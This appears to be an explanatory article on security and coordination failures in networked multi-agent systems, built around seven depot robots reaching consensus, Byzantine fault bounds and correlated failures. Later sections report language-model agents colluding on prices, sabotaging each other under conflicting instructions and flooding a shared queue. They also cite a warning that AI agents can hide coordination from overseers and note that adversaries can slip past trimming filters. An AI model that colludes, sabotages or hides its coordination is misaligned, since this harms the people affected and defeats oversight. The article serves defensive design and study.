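# Security and coordination risks in networked multi-agent systems

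## Agents on a shared network and the three fields that study them

A networked multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs, called agents, that sense, decide and act separately but exchange messages to achieve a shared goal. Examples include delivery robots that share a depot, the controllers of a power grid, phones that jointly train one model, and language-model programs that divide a coding job. Because agents depend on what the others send them, one bad value can spread far through the network.

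A group of agents on a shared network can fail in two broad ways. An agent is compromised when an adversary takes it over or alters its behaviour. A coordination failure occurs when every agent is honest, meaning only that it follows its assigned rule, but the rules combine to produce a bad result. The two can look alike from outside, and either can cause the other. Distributed computing, machine learning and control theory each cover part of the problem, and researchers in each field make different assumptions about the rest.

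### Seven robots agree on a speed

Seven delivery robots circle a depot on a loop track. They need to drive at the same speed so that none hits the robot ahead. Each robot's radio reaches the two robots in front of it and the two behind.

A robot's state is the speed it currently proposes, and its message is that number, broadcast once per round. Engineers draw the network as a graph, with a node for each robot and an edge between any two robots that hear each other. A robot's neighbours are the robots it shares an edge with. Robot 1's neighbours are robots 2, 3, 6 and 7, so it never hears 4 or 5 directly. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) uses the same kind of graph to represent systems as different as smart buildings, where the nodes are appliances and the edges are wireless links, and the inside of a single car, where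 the nodes are electronic control units.

The robots' shared goal is consensus, the agreement of all honest agents on one value. A simple rule gets them there. In each round a robot takes the difference between each neighbour's speed and its own, adds up the differences, multiplies the sum by a small number called the step size, and adds the result to its own speed:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε · Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

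Here xᵢ(k) is the speed of robot i in round k, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. Suppose the robots start at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 2.2 metres per second, and ε = 0.2. Robot 1 receives the speeds 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2. Their differences from its own speed of 1.0 add up to 2.8. Multiplying by ε gives 0.56, so its next speed is 1.56. The table shows the speeds of all seven robots, first when they all follow the rule and then when robot 7 keeps its speed constant.

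| Speed in m/s | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Robot 5 | Robot 6 | Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| All obey, round 1 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| All obey, round 2 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| All obey, round 3 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Robot 7 fixed, round 1 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 2.20 |
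| Robot 7 fixed, round 2 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 2.20 |
| Robot 7 fixed, round 3 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

When all seven robots follow the rule, the gap between the fastest and the slowest shrinks from 1.2 m/s to 0.04 m/s in three rounds. The speeds approach 1.6 m/s, the average of the starting values, although no robot receives information from all the others. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2006) states that agents on a connected network with two-way links converge to the average of their starting values if the step size is below one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. For the robots that limit is 0.25, and a step far above it makes the speeds swing instead of settling.

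Olfati-Saber and colleagues published the journal version in 2007, and a later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects a serious mistake and some inaccuracies in it. A simple argument that doesn't rely on the paper shows why the two-way case ends at the average. Robot 2 loses whatever robot 1 gains from the difference between them, so the seven speeds always add up to 11.2. If they become equal, each must be 1.6.

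### The robot that never changes its value

In the lower half of the table, robot 7 keeps broadcasting 2.2 m/s, and the other six drift towards that value. They average about 2.0 m/s by round 10, and after about 35 rounds all six are within 0.01 m/s of 2.2.

The six robots can only settle at robot 7's speed. Once the speeds stop changing, the differences between the slowest of the six and its neighbours add up to zero and none of them is negative, so every neighbour must be driving at the same speed. The same then holds for the neighbours' neighbours, and so on along the chain to robot 7. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves a more general version, in which each agent also pursues a private objective. An agent that holds a constant value pulls all the others to it, as long as its value can reach them through some chain of links and the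 steps towards the private objectives shrink to zero. The value doesn't have to be sensible, so if robot 7 had broadcast 5 m/s, the rule would have led the others to that speed too.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) calls such an agent stubborn, meaning that its opinion stays the same whatever the others' opinions are. A group with one stubborn agent can still reach consensus, but only on that agent's opinion, and two stubborn agents that disagree make consensus impossible. If robot 1 holds 1.0 while robot 7 holds 2.2, the other five settle at different speeds between about 1.47 and 1.73.

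A stubborn agent may be a leader that an operator has appointed to set the pace, rather than a fault or an attack. *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices* (2014) notes that researchers use the terms "stubborn agents" or "leaders" depending on the context. A jammed speed controller, a hijacked radio and an appointed leader can all produce the same row of numbers, so an engineer has to find out who fixed the value and why to tell them apart. The distinction matters most for predicting which node will be affected next. Pirani and colleagues point out that a random fault strikes any one of n nodes with probability 1/n, whereas an attacker who knows the network picks the node whose loss does the most damage.

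### Agreement on what, and by when

With robot 7 stuck, the six honest robots still reach consensus, but on a speed above all their initial proposals, which were between 1.0 and 2.0 m/s. Distributed computing also distinguishes validity, which means that the decision is an allowed one, from liveness, which means that a decision is eventually reached. If the depot requires the common speed to be within the range of the honest proposals, the stuck robot has violated validity but not liveness.

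Designers choose which final values to allow, and papers differ on this choice. In experiments with language-model agents, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) counts a consensus as valid only if the final value is one that an honest agent proposed at the start. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) counts it as valid whenever all honest agents hold the same value at the end, whatever that value is. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. The robots' 1.6 m/s would pass the stricter test only because robot 4 happened to start at that speed; an average usually doesn't match any agent's initial proposal. The averaging rule also brings the speeds closer and closer together but generally doesn't make them exactly equal, so a designer who uses it has to specify how small the remaining difference must be.

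Liveness can fail even when every agent is honest. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games in which 4, 8 or 16 honest agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid consensus, and the share fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. In most of the failed games, the agents stalled until time ran out. For the larger of the two models tested, warning in the prompt that there might be malicious peers lowered the rate of valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters) and from a single family, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. The games do show that agents can fail to coordinate on a very simple task, even with no attackers or conflicting preferences.

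### What each field asks and what it leaves out

Researchers in distributed computing ask whether the honest agents can agree no matter what the bad ones send. A typical result applies to every system with a given number of agents, number of bad agents and way of delivering messages. Pirani and colleagues observe that the earliest work mostly assumed simple networks, such as one in which every agent hears every other. These proofs leave out the physics of the agents. In a proof about agreement, a robot that decides on 1.6 m/s has that speed immediately, whereas a loaded robot on a real track needs time to brake, may overshoot, and may be reacting to an outdated message about its neighbour's speed.

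Control theorists start from that lag and ask whether the group settles or oscillates. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analyse convergence when links come and go and messages arrive late. For a long time the field left adversaries aside. Olfati-Saber and colleagues consider only cooperative agents, and according to Pirani and colleagues, early fault-tolerant control methods were not equipped for deliberate attack. The larger gap today concerns learned policies, behaviour that comes from training and that nobody can write down as a short formula. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses the averaging rule as a baseline for debates between language-model agents, starting from their actual first-round beliefs. The rule fits poorly because, with a small step, every new value is a weighted average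 of old ones, so it can never describe a debate that ends outside the range in which it began. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further towards such agents, but its stability conditions rest on bounds that are hard to check for a language model, and it treats a single agent in a feedback loop, leaving groups for later work.

Machine learning researchers worry that an attacker will corrupt the learned behaviour itself, through planted training data, doctored updates or text that a language model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. They often study one model, or one server that collects updates from many devices, and tend to overlook which agents communicate and how delayed their messages are. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, compared eight earlier surveys of language models in settings such as driving, robotics, power systems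 and control design. Three did not consider networks, and none made stability and safety a central subject. Du and Chan made the comparison to show why their own survey was needed, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap they describe matches the limitations reported in the control papers.

This division of labour is awkward for the depot. Suppose the robots learned their preferred speeds from driving logs, someone doctored robot 7's logs, and the radio delivers messages one round late. A specialist from any one of the three fields could explain part of the convoy's resulting behaviour, and might reasonably treat the rest as noise.

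### How the fields met

Agreement by repeated averaging predates these applications. Olfati-Saber and colleagues trace it to management science and statistics in the 1960s, particularly DeGroot's work on how a group of experts might pool its opinions. Computer scientists studied how to reach agreement when some participants fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, published by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in 1982, describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send different reports to different colleagues. An agent that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending such conflicting reports, is now called a Byzantine agent. The same three researchers had shown in 1980 that, in the basic setting, agreement requires that fewer than a third of the group be traitors. Control theorists studied distributed agreement separately, and their work expanded in the 2000s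 with applications to flocking, vehicle formations and sensor networks.

In the 2010s the two lines of research joined in work on resilient consensus. Computer scientists had already devised the trimming filter, with which an agent discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging the rest. Control theorists asked which kinds of network the filter works on when each agent knows only its own neighbours. Sundaram and Gharesifard applied the idea to optimisation, where every agent has a private cost function and the group looks for the value with the lowest total cost. Joint training of a model has the same form, and in the same decade researchers developed learning methods that tolerate Byzantine agents.

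Their paper also contains a theorem about methods that always find the best joint answer when every agent is honest. If the private functions can be any convex functions with bounded slopes, one agent can steer the whole group to an answer of its choosing and escape detection. It only has to behave as if it had a different private function, and no observer can tell the difference because it could legitimately have had that function. A method that resists such an agent therefore cannot always find the best joint answer, even when every agent is honest.

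Language-model agents made machine learning a full part of this research. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which a leader proposes an answer and the rest vote on it. Several malicious leaders in a row can severely delay such a group, so Jo and Park let all agents propose answers and combined the evaluators' scores with a kind of median that withstands a dishonest minority. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that in teams of language models, as in older computer networks, each agent sees only its own context, works at the same time as the others, communicates by message and makes mistakes. They also name two limits to the analogy. The messages are in natural language and open to interpretation, and an agent can fail by giving a plausible wrong answer, whereas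 classical models assume well-defined faults.

Anand and Pappas tested how much of the older theory still holds for agents that run on language models. They asked 15 honest agents, all running a 3-billion-parameter model, to agree on a whole number while a varying number of malicious agents interfered. The honest agents often failed even when there were few enough malicious ones for a sound algorithm to succeed. Placing a trimming filter in front of each honest agent raised agreement to nearly 100% without any change to the model. However, the test favoured the filter, because the malicious agents were told to push towards the ends of the scale, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas say that a subtler adversary could evade it by staying within the honest agents' range.

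Du and Chan attempt the corresponding step for feedback control. They treat a language model's slow replies as delay, its failed calls as lost messages and its plausible errors as a bounded disturbance, and they place the model above a fast conventional controller that keeps the machine stable. Their stability argument assumes a bound on the model's errors, so they describe it as "a design template, not a theorem". They call the missing proofs the field's central open problem.

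## Deciding which failures to plan for

A guarantee that a group of agents will agree, learn or steer correctly holds only for the failures its designer planned for. For the seven depot robots, an engineer has to decide what a bad robot might do and how many might be bad at once. A bad agent is any agent that departs from its assigned rule, for whatever reason, and f is the largest number of bad agents the design has to tolerate.

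*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for both safety and security engineers. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the incorrect part of the system's state that results, and a failure occurs when users start to receive incorrect service. A component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it. If a worn chip freezes robot 7's speed controller, the worn chip is the fault, the frozen speed is the error, and the broadcast of 2.2 m/s is robot 7's failure. For the convoy, that broadcast is only a fault, and the convoy fails if the wrong speed spreads to the other robots.

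### From a silent robot to a lying one

A crash is the mildest fault because the robot stops sending and its neighbours carry on without it. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by going silent. Engineers can design a robot to fail this way, for instance with a circuit that cuts its radio whenever its two speed sensors disagree.

Lost and late messages cause more trouble, because the receiver can't tell a slow neighbour from a dead one. A robot that waits 50 milliseconds for a message that takes 60 will treat a healthy neighbour as crashed. *Bernoulli Meets PBFT* (2020) analyses how lost messages affect PBFT, a protocol for reaching agreement despite Byzantine agents, and groups badly set timeouts with broken links. Such protocols have to collect enough messages at each of several consecutive steps, so a design that tolerates two faulty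 robots out of seven can stall because of bad links or timeouts even when all seven robots are working.

A wrong value that reaches every neighbour alike, such as robot 7's constant 2.2 m/s, is even worse. Pirani and colleagues call an adversarial agent "malicious" if it sends arbitrary values but sends the same ones to every neighbour. The label doesn't imply a motive, since a jammed controller can send the same messages.

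A Byzantine agent can also send different values to different neighbours. Robot 7 might report 3 m/s to robot 1 and 1 m/s to robot 6, and the honest robots would then have to find out what the others heard as well as what robot 7 is doing. According to Pirani and colleagues, which model fits depends on the communication medium. When agents broadcast by radio or watch each other through cameras, all of a faulty agent's neighbours receive the same false value, whereas separate wired links let it send a different one to each. The depot uses radio, so robot 7 can only send the same false value to every robot, unless the robots also exchange individually addressed messages. A Byzantine failure doesn't require an adversary, because one receiver may read a weak transmitter's signal correctly while another misreads it.

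A design that tolerates f Byzantine agents also tolerates f agents that send consistent wrong values or nothing. Many designers therefore plan only for Byzantine behaviour.

### Counting bad agents over the network or per neighbourhood

Most proofs assume a limit on the number of bad agents in the whole network. Pirani and colleagues call a set of agents f-total if it has at most f members. They call it f-local if every agent outside the set has at most f neighbours in it. Every f-total set is also f-local, but an f-local set can have many more than f members.

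Suppose a hundred robots drive round a longer loop, each still hearing the two ahead and the two behind. If every fifth robot is bad, each honest robot hears exactly one bad robot, so a defence that works against one bad neighbour could cope with all twenty. Counting the bad neighbours of each robot is useful for large networks because the total number of bad agents can grow with the network. It makes no difference on the seven-robot loop, where any two bad robots would share an honest neighbour, so a limit of one bad neighbour per honest robot allows only one bad robot in total.

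Limiting the number of bad neighbours per agent is a safe assumption only if the bad agents stay spread out. Two robots on the long loop share a neighbour if they are within four places of each other, so two random breakdowns exceed a limit of one bad neighbour with probability of about 8% (8/99). An attacker who can take over two robots will pick two adjacent ones, which always breaks the limit.

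### What separates an attack from an accident

An agent can stop following its rule without being compromised. A robot with a worn sensor, for example, counts towards f like any other faulty robot, even though no adversary has altered it.

Attacks differ from accidents in intent. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm. A deliberate act can still be nonmalicious. For example, an operator who overrides robot 7's speed limit to clear a queue has made a bad decision, but may recognise it as a fault only after a collision. Their classification also separates accidents from incompetence, which a board of inquiry or a court may have to judge. They sort faults by eight criteria, including malice, whether the fault arose during development or use, and whether it came from inside or outside the system.

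An intruder usually needs an existing weakness, such as a program that doesn't check the length of its input, and often a programmer left it there by mistake. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion with physical interference that "exploits" a lack of shielding. An engineer who removes the weakness doesn't need to know who or what would have used it. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with unintentional harm and security engineers with intentional harm, but a false speed reading can make a robot brake too late whether it comes from a loose wire or an intruder. A rule that keeps the robots far enough apart when a reading is wrong protects against both.

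Intent matters more when the engineer estimates how many robots will be bad and which ones. Pirani and colleagues note that an adversary may choose its targets to do the most damage, to be least visible or to use the least effort. Compromised agents can also collude. In the standard model, they can know the entire network, the information each agent holds and the algorithm it runs, and can plan their actions together.

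An adversary may also hide. Pirani and colleagues mention an attack that planted code in a car's communications unit and erased every trace of it after a crash. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents can conceal their coordination in messages that look harmless even to an overseer who sees them all. A worn sensor does not change its readings in response to a defence, but an adversary can, for instance by sending less extreme values that get past a trimming filter.

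None of these signs proves an attack. A breakdown can hit the most important robot by chance, and agents running the same software may act together without communicating.

### Failures among honest agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but choose actions that don't fit together, as when two robots each move aside to let the other pass and block each other again. In conflict, agents want different outcomes and do damage in pursuing them. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that the people affected don't want. The paper treats security as one of seven risk factors, which also include network effects and information asymmetries, rather than as a fourth kind of failure. This is sensible because a compromised agent can trigger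 any of the three.

Not all authors mean the same thing by "coordination failure". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term only for agents that work at cross-purposes, and lists collusion and cascading failure (one agent's error spreading through the others) as separate categories. Under a broader definition that covers every bad group outcome arising without a compromised agent, all three can be coordination failures.

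All three of Hammond's failures appear in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one experiment, swarms of up to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based game. At 80 agents, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Two newer models avoided most of this miscoordination by rarely editing each other's files. In a separate test, agents with contradictory instructions for one program sabotaged each other.

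Anthropic studied collusion by placing three to eight agents in a pricing game. All the agents had the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny when they had no direct channel, by using a public list of offers. Each agent was pursuing its assigned goal, so an investigator looking for a hijacked agent to explain the identical prices would have found none.

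### Whether to plan for the worst everywhere

Some designers assume Byzantine behaviour throughout. They argue that they then don't need to consider motive, because a proof that covers any behaviour covers a worn chip, an operator's mistake and an intruder. Avižienis and colleagues agree that the assumption also reduces the risk that a component will fail in a way the designer did not plan for.

Protecting against Byzantine agents requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable. If agents only crash, common protocols keep working as long as a majority is running, so five agents can survive two crashes. Tolerating two Byzantine agents takes at least seven agents in total, because fewer than a third can be Byzantine. The two extra agents, and the extra software that checks what each agent told the others, can also fail.

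In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) object to planning for a fixed maximum number of failures, f. A protocol that is correct when up to f machines fail treats all machines as equally likely to fail and does not account for how often more than f will fail. They propose protocols that use each machine's failure curve, which is its probability of failure over time. An old robot would then count for less than a new one, and the designer could add redundancy where it reduces the risk most. Failure curves are less useful against an attacker, who may choose the newest robot because everybody trusts it.

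Another objection is that the worst-case model can miss failures in which every agent is honest. The seven robots might agree on 1.6 m/s, an allowed speed, just as a gate ahead of them closes. The agreement protocol has worked as specified, but the robots still hit the gate. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault: the system does what its specification requires, but the specification doesn't capture what the users need. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents can be safe individually but unsafe as a group. They also note that the threat models behind Byzantine fault tolerance leave out autonomous agents that communicate in free-form language.

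A defence against bad agents can cause an honest group to fail. Pirani and colleagues give an example with two teams of four robots. Each robot hears its three team-mates and one robot from the other team. One team starts at 1 m/s and the other at 2 m/s, and every robot uses a trimming filter set to protect against one bad neighbour. Each robot hears only one value that differs from its own, the one from the other team, and the filter discards it. The teams never agree on a speed, although all eight robots are honest and an attacker would have to remove four of them to split the network.

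The two arguments concern different decisions, so an engineer can accept most of both. Byzantine protection is justified where one false message could cause a serious loss, for example when robots decide who may enter a crossing. A less demanding fault model is enough for less dangerous decisions. In either case, failures among honest agents need separate planning, because a larger f does not prevent them and can make the filter's problem worse.

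### When failures share a cause

The worst-case model lets a bad agent behave in any way but still limits how many agents can be bad, and designers usually justify that limit by assuming that agents fail independently. Suppose each of the seven robots has a 1% chance of going bad during a shift. A Byzantine-tolerant design for seven robots can survive two bad ones, so it loses its guarantee when three or more go bad. There are 35 ways to choose three robots out of seven, so the probability of exactly three going bad is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or about 3.36 in 100,000. Adding the cases of four to seven brings the total to about 3.4 in 100,000.

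Now suppose that the 1% comes from one flaw in software that all seven share. Either all of the robots have the problem during the shift or none do, so the chance of losing the guarantee is 1%, nearly 300 times higher, even though each robot is as reliable as before. The table also shows a mixed case, in which 0.1% of each robot's 1% comes from a shared flaw and the other 0.9% from causes of its own. It also includes a larger group that can survive three bad agents.

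| Chance per 100,000 shifts of exceeding f | Seven robots, f = 2 | Ten robots, f = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| One tenth of each robot's risk shared | 102 | 100 |
| All of the risk shared | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding three robots cuts the independent risk by a factor of about 17 but doesn't change the shared risk. Even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, the shared part accounts for nearly all of the danger.

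Avižienis and colleagues use "related faults" for faults with a common cause and "common-mode failures" for failures that result from similar errors. Identical copies of a component protect well against hardware wearing out, because two chips rarely wear out at the same moment. But a reproducible design flaw is present in every copy, so protecting against it requires separate designs that do the same job. Likewise, an intruder who finds a way into one robot can use it on every robot with the same software.

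*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for groups of language models that check each other's decisions, warns that checkers with the same model family, prompt template or source documents may all make the same mistake. In that case, a simple majority vote is a weak safeguard. The proposal assumes that the errors of two such checkers may be highly correlated unless measurements support a lower figure, and it chooses a mixture of models for each vote.

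Anthropic's experiments show how alike agents built on the same model can be. When 30 such agents came online together to write a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another task, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they had learned.

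Agents that share a strategy for using a scarce resource can cause more serious problems than agents that share a name. Anthropic found this when agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that asked for a turn 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. No agent was compromised; each used a reasonable way to get its own job through, which stops working once every agent does it.

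These figures come from individual runs that Anthropic picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often such jams occur. The agents were also all Claude models in nearly identical situations, whereas Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to have different backgrounds and makers. Still, the experiments show that 30 copies of a model can't be treated as 30 independent opinions unless someone has measured how often they err together.

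One remedy is to list the sets of agents that may fail together, instead of setting a single limit f on how many may fail. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) calls this list a "fault domain". If robots 3 and 4 in a team of seven have batteries from the same faulty batch, the list includes that pair. It can leave out robots 1 and 2 as a pair if their joint failure is very unlikely. A limit of f = 2 would require the design to survive the failure of any of the 21 possible pairs, but would not cover a flaw that made robots 5, 6 and 7 fail together.

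### Choosing f and writing down the assumptions

An engineer can work through the choice in the following order. The depot supplies the examples.

1. **List the losses to prevent.** These might be a collision, or a convoy that stands still for more than a minute. Losses are easier to list than attackers, and the same loss may result from an attack, a breakdown or a bad rule.

2. **Write down the worst behaviour to expect from each agent and link.** For the depot this could be a consistent wrong speed over the broadcast radio, Byzantine messages over any individually addressed channel, and up to one lost message in twenty. The reason belongs beside each entry, because a later change of radio may invalidate it.

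3. **List what the agents share.** Common software, models, prompts, training data, chargers, suppliers and administrator passwords all belong here. Each shared item defines a set of agents that may fail together.

4. **Calculate f for independent breakdowns.** If the depot accepts one shift in 10,000 with more than f bad robots and each robot has a 1% risk, f = 1 is too low, since two or more go bad in about 20 shifts out of 10,000. With f = 2 the figure is about 0.34. Measured rates for each robot are better than a common 1%, if the depot has them.

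5. **Compare f with the shared sets and with the reach of an intruder.** Reliable probabilities for attacks are hard to obtain, and Avižienis and colleagues saw no widely accepted basis for them in 2004. The engineer can still count how many robots one stolen password would open. If the answer is seven, f = 2 offers no protection against that theft, and separate passwords will help more than an eighth robot.

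6. **State how the count works and what happens beyond it.** The record should say whether f applies to the whole network or to each neighbourhood. Aerospace specifications use sequences such as "fail-operational, fail-operational, fail-safe", meaning that the system keeps working after the first two failures and stops safely after the third. The depot could adopt the same sequence, provided that the stop doesn't depend on the robots agreeing to it.

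7. **Plan separately for a group with no bad agents.** The engineer should ask what happens if all seven robots make the same choice at the same moment, if their goals conflict, or if the protective filter discards honest values. None of these cases uses up any of f.

8. **Name who can check and correct each assumption.** Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The depot's owner can inspect all seven robots. If robots from other companies join the loop, the owner will need a contract that entitles it to know what software they run. On an open network nobody may be able to verify f or find out which agents share a model, and the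 safer course is to limit what a message from an unknown agent can set in motion.

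## Checking how many bad agents a network can bear

Once the depot has chosen f, an engineer can check whether the network would survive that many bad robots. The answer depends on how many robots there are, which ones hear each other, and how much each knows about the rest of the network. Three layouts of the seven robots give different answers. In a ring, each robot hears only the robots directly ahead and behind. In the depot's loop, each hears the two ahead and the two behind. In a complete network, each hears all six others.

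### One liar among three

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) derives the minimum group size from a case with three agents. Suppose robot 1 leads and sends the order "go" or "stop" to robots 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they received. Any one of the three may be Byzantine. Honest followers must take the same action, and they must obey the leader if it is honest.

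Robot 2 receives "go", but robot 3 reports that it received "stop". Either robot 3 is lying about an honest leader's order, or the leader sent different orders to the two followers. If robot 3 is lying, robot 2 has to obey the leader and go. Since robot 2 can't tell the two situations apart, it also goes when the leader is the liar. By the same reasoning, robot 3 has to stop when it receives "stop" from the leader and robot 2 reports "go". A lying leader can therefore make one honest follower go and the other stop. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep behaving like an honest robot that received the other order.

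The same argument covers larger groups. Suppose some method let six robots survive two Byzantine ones among them. Three robots could then each run the programs of two of the six. One Byzantine robot would corrupt only two programs, so the method would protect three robots against one Byzantine robot, which is impossible. So no group of 3f or fewer agents can survive f Byzantine ones. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that 3f + 1 agents are enough if every agent can message every other. Seven such robots can therefore survive at most two Byzantine ones.

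The bound also applies to robots that have no leader and start from their own proposals. If a group of fewer than 3f + 1 such robots could agree, it could also solve the version with a leader, which the bound rules out, by having each robot propose the order it received. Anand and Pappas note that exact agreement also needs at least f + 1 rounds of messages, so tolerating two Byzantine robots takes at least three rounds.

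### Enough separate routes

Robots on the ring have to rely on others to pass messages along. Suppose robot 1 needs robot 4's starting speed, 1.6 m/s. The figure can travel through robots 3 and 2 or through robots 5, 6 and 7. If robot 2 changes it to 3 m/s, robot 1 receives two different figures and can't tell which is correct.

A third route that shares no robot with the other two would show which figure is true. Against f liars, 2f + 1 separate routes are enough, because at most f of them deliver a false figure and at least f + 1 deliver the true one. Pirani and colleagues connect this argument to Menger's theorem, which states that a network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it, equals the largest number of separate routes guaranteed between every pair of agents. On the depot's loop, robot 4's speed can reach robot 1 through robot 2, robot 3, robot 6, or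 robots 5 and 7. One liar can falsify only one of these four reports, which leaves three true ones, but two liars on different routes can produce a tie.

No method can exceed this limit. If the connectivity is 2f or less, some set of at most 2f agents separates the network into two sides. That set can be split into two halves of at most f agents each. If the halves give conflicting reports about the far side, agents on the near side can't tell which half is lying. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) restates Dolev's 1982 proof that the honest agents can always agree if and only if f is less than half the connectivity and less than a third of the number of agents. The ring has connectivity 2, so it tolerates no Byzantine robots. The loop has connectivity 4 and tolerates one, and the complete network tolerates two.

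An engineer can quickly check the connectivity of a large network with standard algorithms that count the separate routes between agents. The smallest number of neighbours any agent has is an immediate upper limit on connectivity, because removing all of that agent's neighbours cuts it off.

Radio stops a bad robot from telling different neighbours different things. Even so, according to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), f coordinated bad agents can prevent agreement on certain functions of the starting values if the network's connectivity is 2f or less, whatever method the honest agents use.

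### Signed messages and late messages

A digital signature is a code that everyone can check but only the sender can produce. With signatures, robot 3 can't invent an order from robot 1. If robot 1 signs both "go" and "stop", the followers discover this when they exchange messages and can fall back on a default such as stopping. Honest followers can then agree on a leader's order no matter how many of the others are bad.

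When robots start from their own proposals, they still need an honest majority. Suppose that three of six robots propose "go" and three propose "stop", that all their signatures are valid, and that f is 3. If all honest robots propose the same thing, they must choose it. The "go" robots can't rule out that the other three are all bad, so they must choose "go", and the "stop" robots must choose "stop" for the same reason. Signatures therefore raise the limit from just under a third to just under a half, so a group of seven robots can tolerate three bad ones. Signatures also reduce the number of routes required to f + 1, because one honest route is enough to deliver a signed message intact. The ring can then tolerate one bad robot, and the loop can tolerate three.

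A reading with a valid signature can still be false, and anyone who steals a robot's key can sign whatever they like. Signatures can also fail to protect against hardware faults, because a weak signal may pass the signature check at one receiver and fail it at another.

These results assume a known limit on how late a message can arrive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that without such a limit, no deterministic method can guarantee that the honest agents reach a decision, even if the only possible fault is one agent crashing. Designers usually give up part of liveness. Their protocols never let honest agents reach different decisions, but guarantee a decision only once messages start to arrive on time. Other protocols use random choices, which make an endless delay vanishingly unlikely.

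Such protocols need 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, even with signatures. A robot can't wait for more than n − f of the n robots, because the remaining f may never answer. With seven robots and f = 2, it waits for five. Any two sets of five share at least three robots, so at least one honest robot belongs to both, and it won't support two different decisions. With six robots, it can wait for only four, and two sets of four may share only two robots. Those two could both be Byzantine and sign a different decision for each set.

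The 1985 proof concerns a final decision. Robots that only have to bring their speeds closer and closer together can do so even if delays have no limit. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2012), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks*, analyse a method for this in networks where every bad agent has to send all its neighbours the same message.

### What malice costs

The counts so far assume that bad agents behave as badly as possible. Pasqualetti and colleagues ask how much easier the task becomes when the bad agents have merely broken down. They study linear consensus networks, in which agents average values with fixed weights. The depot's rule is an example, since each robot gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the five speeds it uses. An honest robot that knows the whole network and all the weights can work out what its neighbours should be sending. The difference between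 those expected values and the ones it receives, called the residual, can show which robot is not following the rule.

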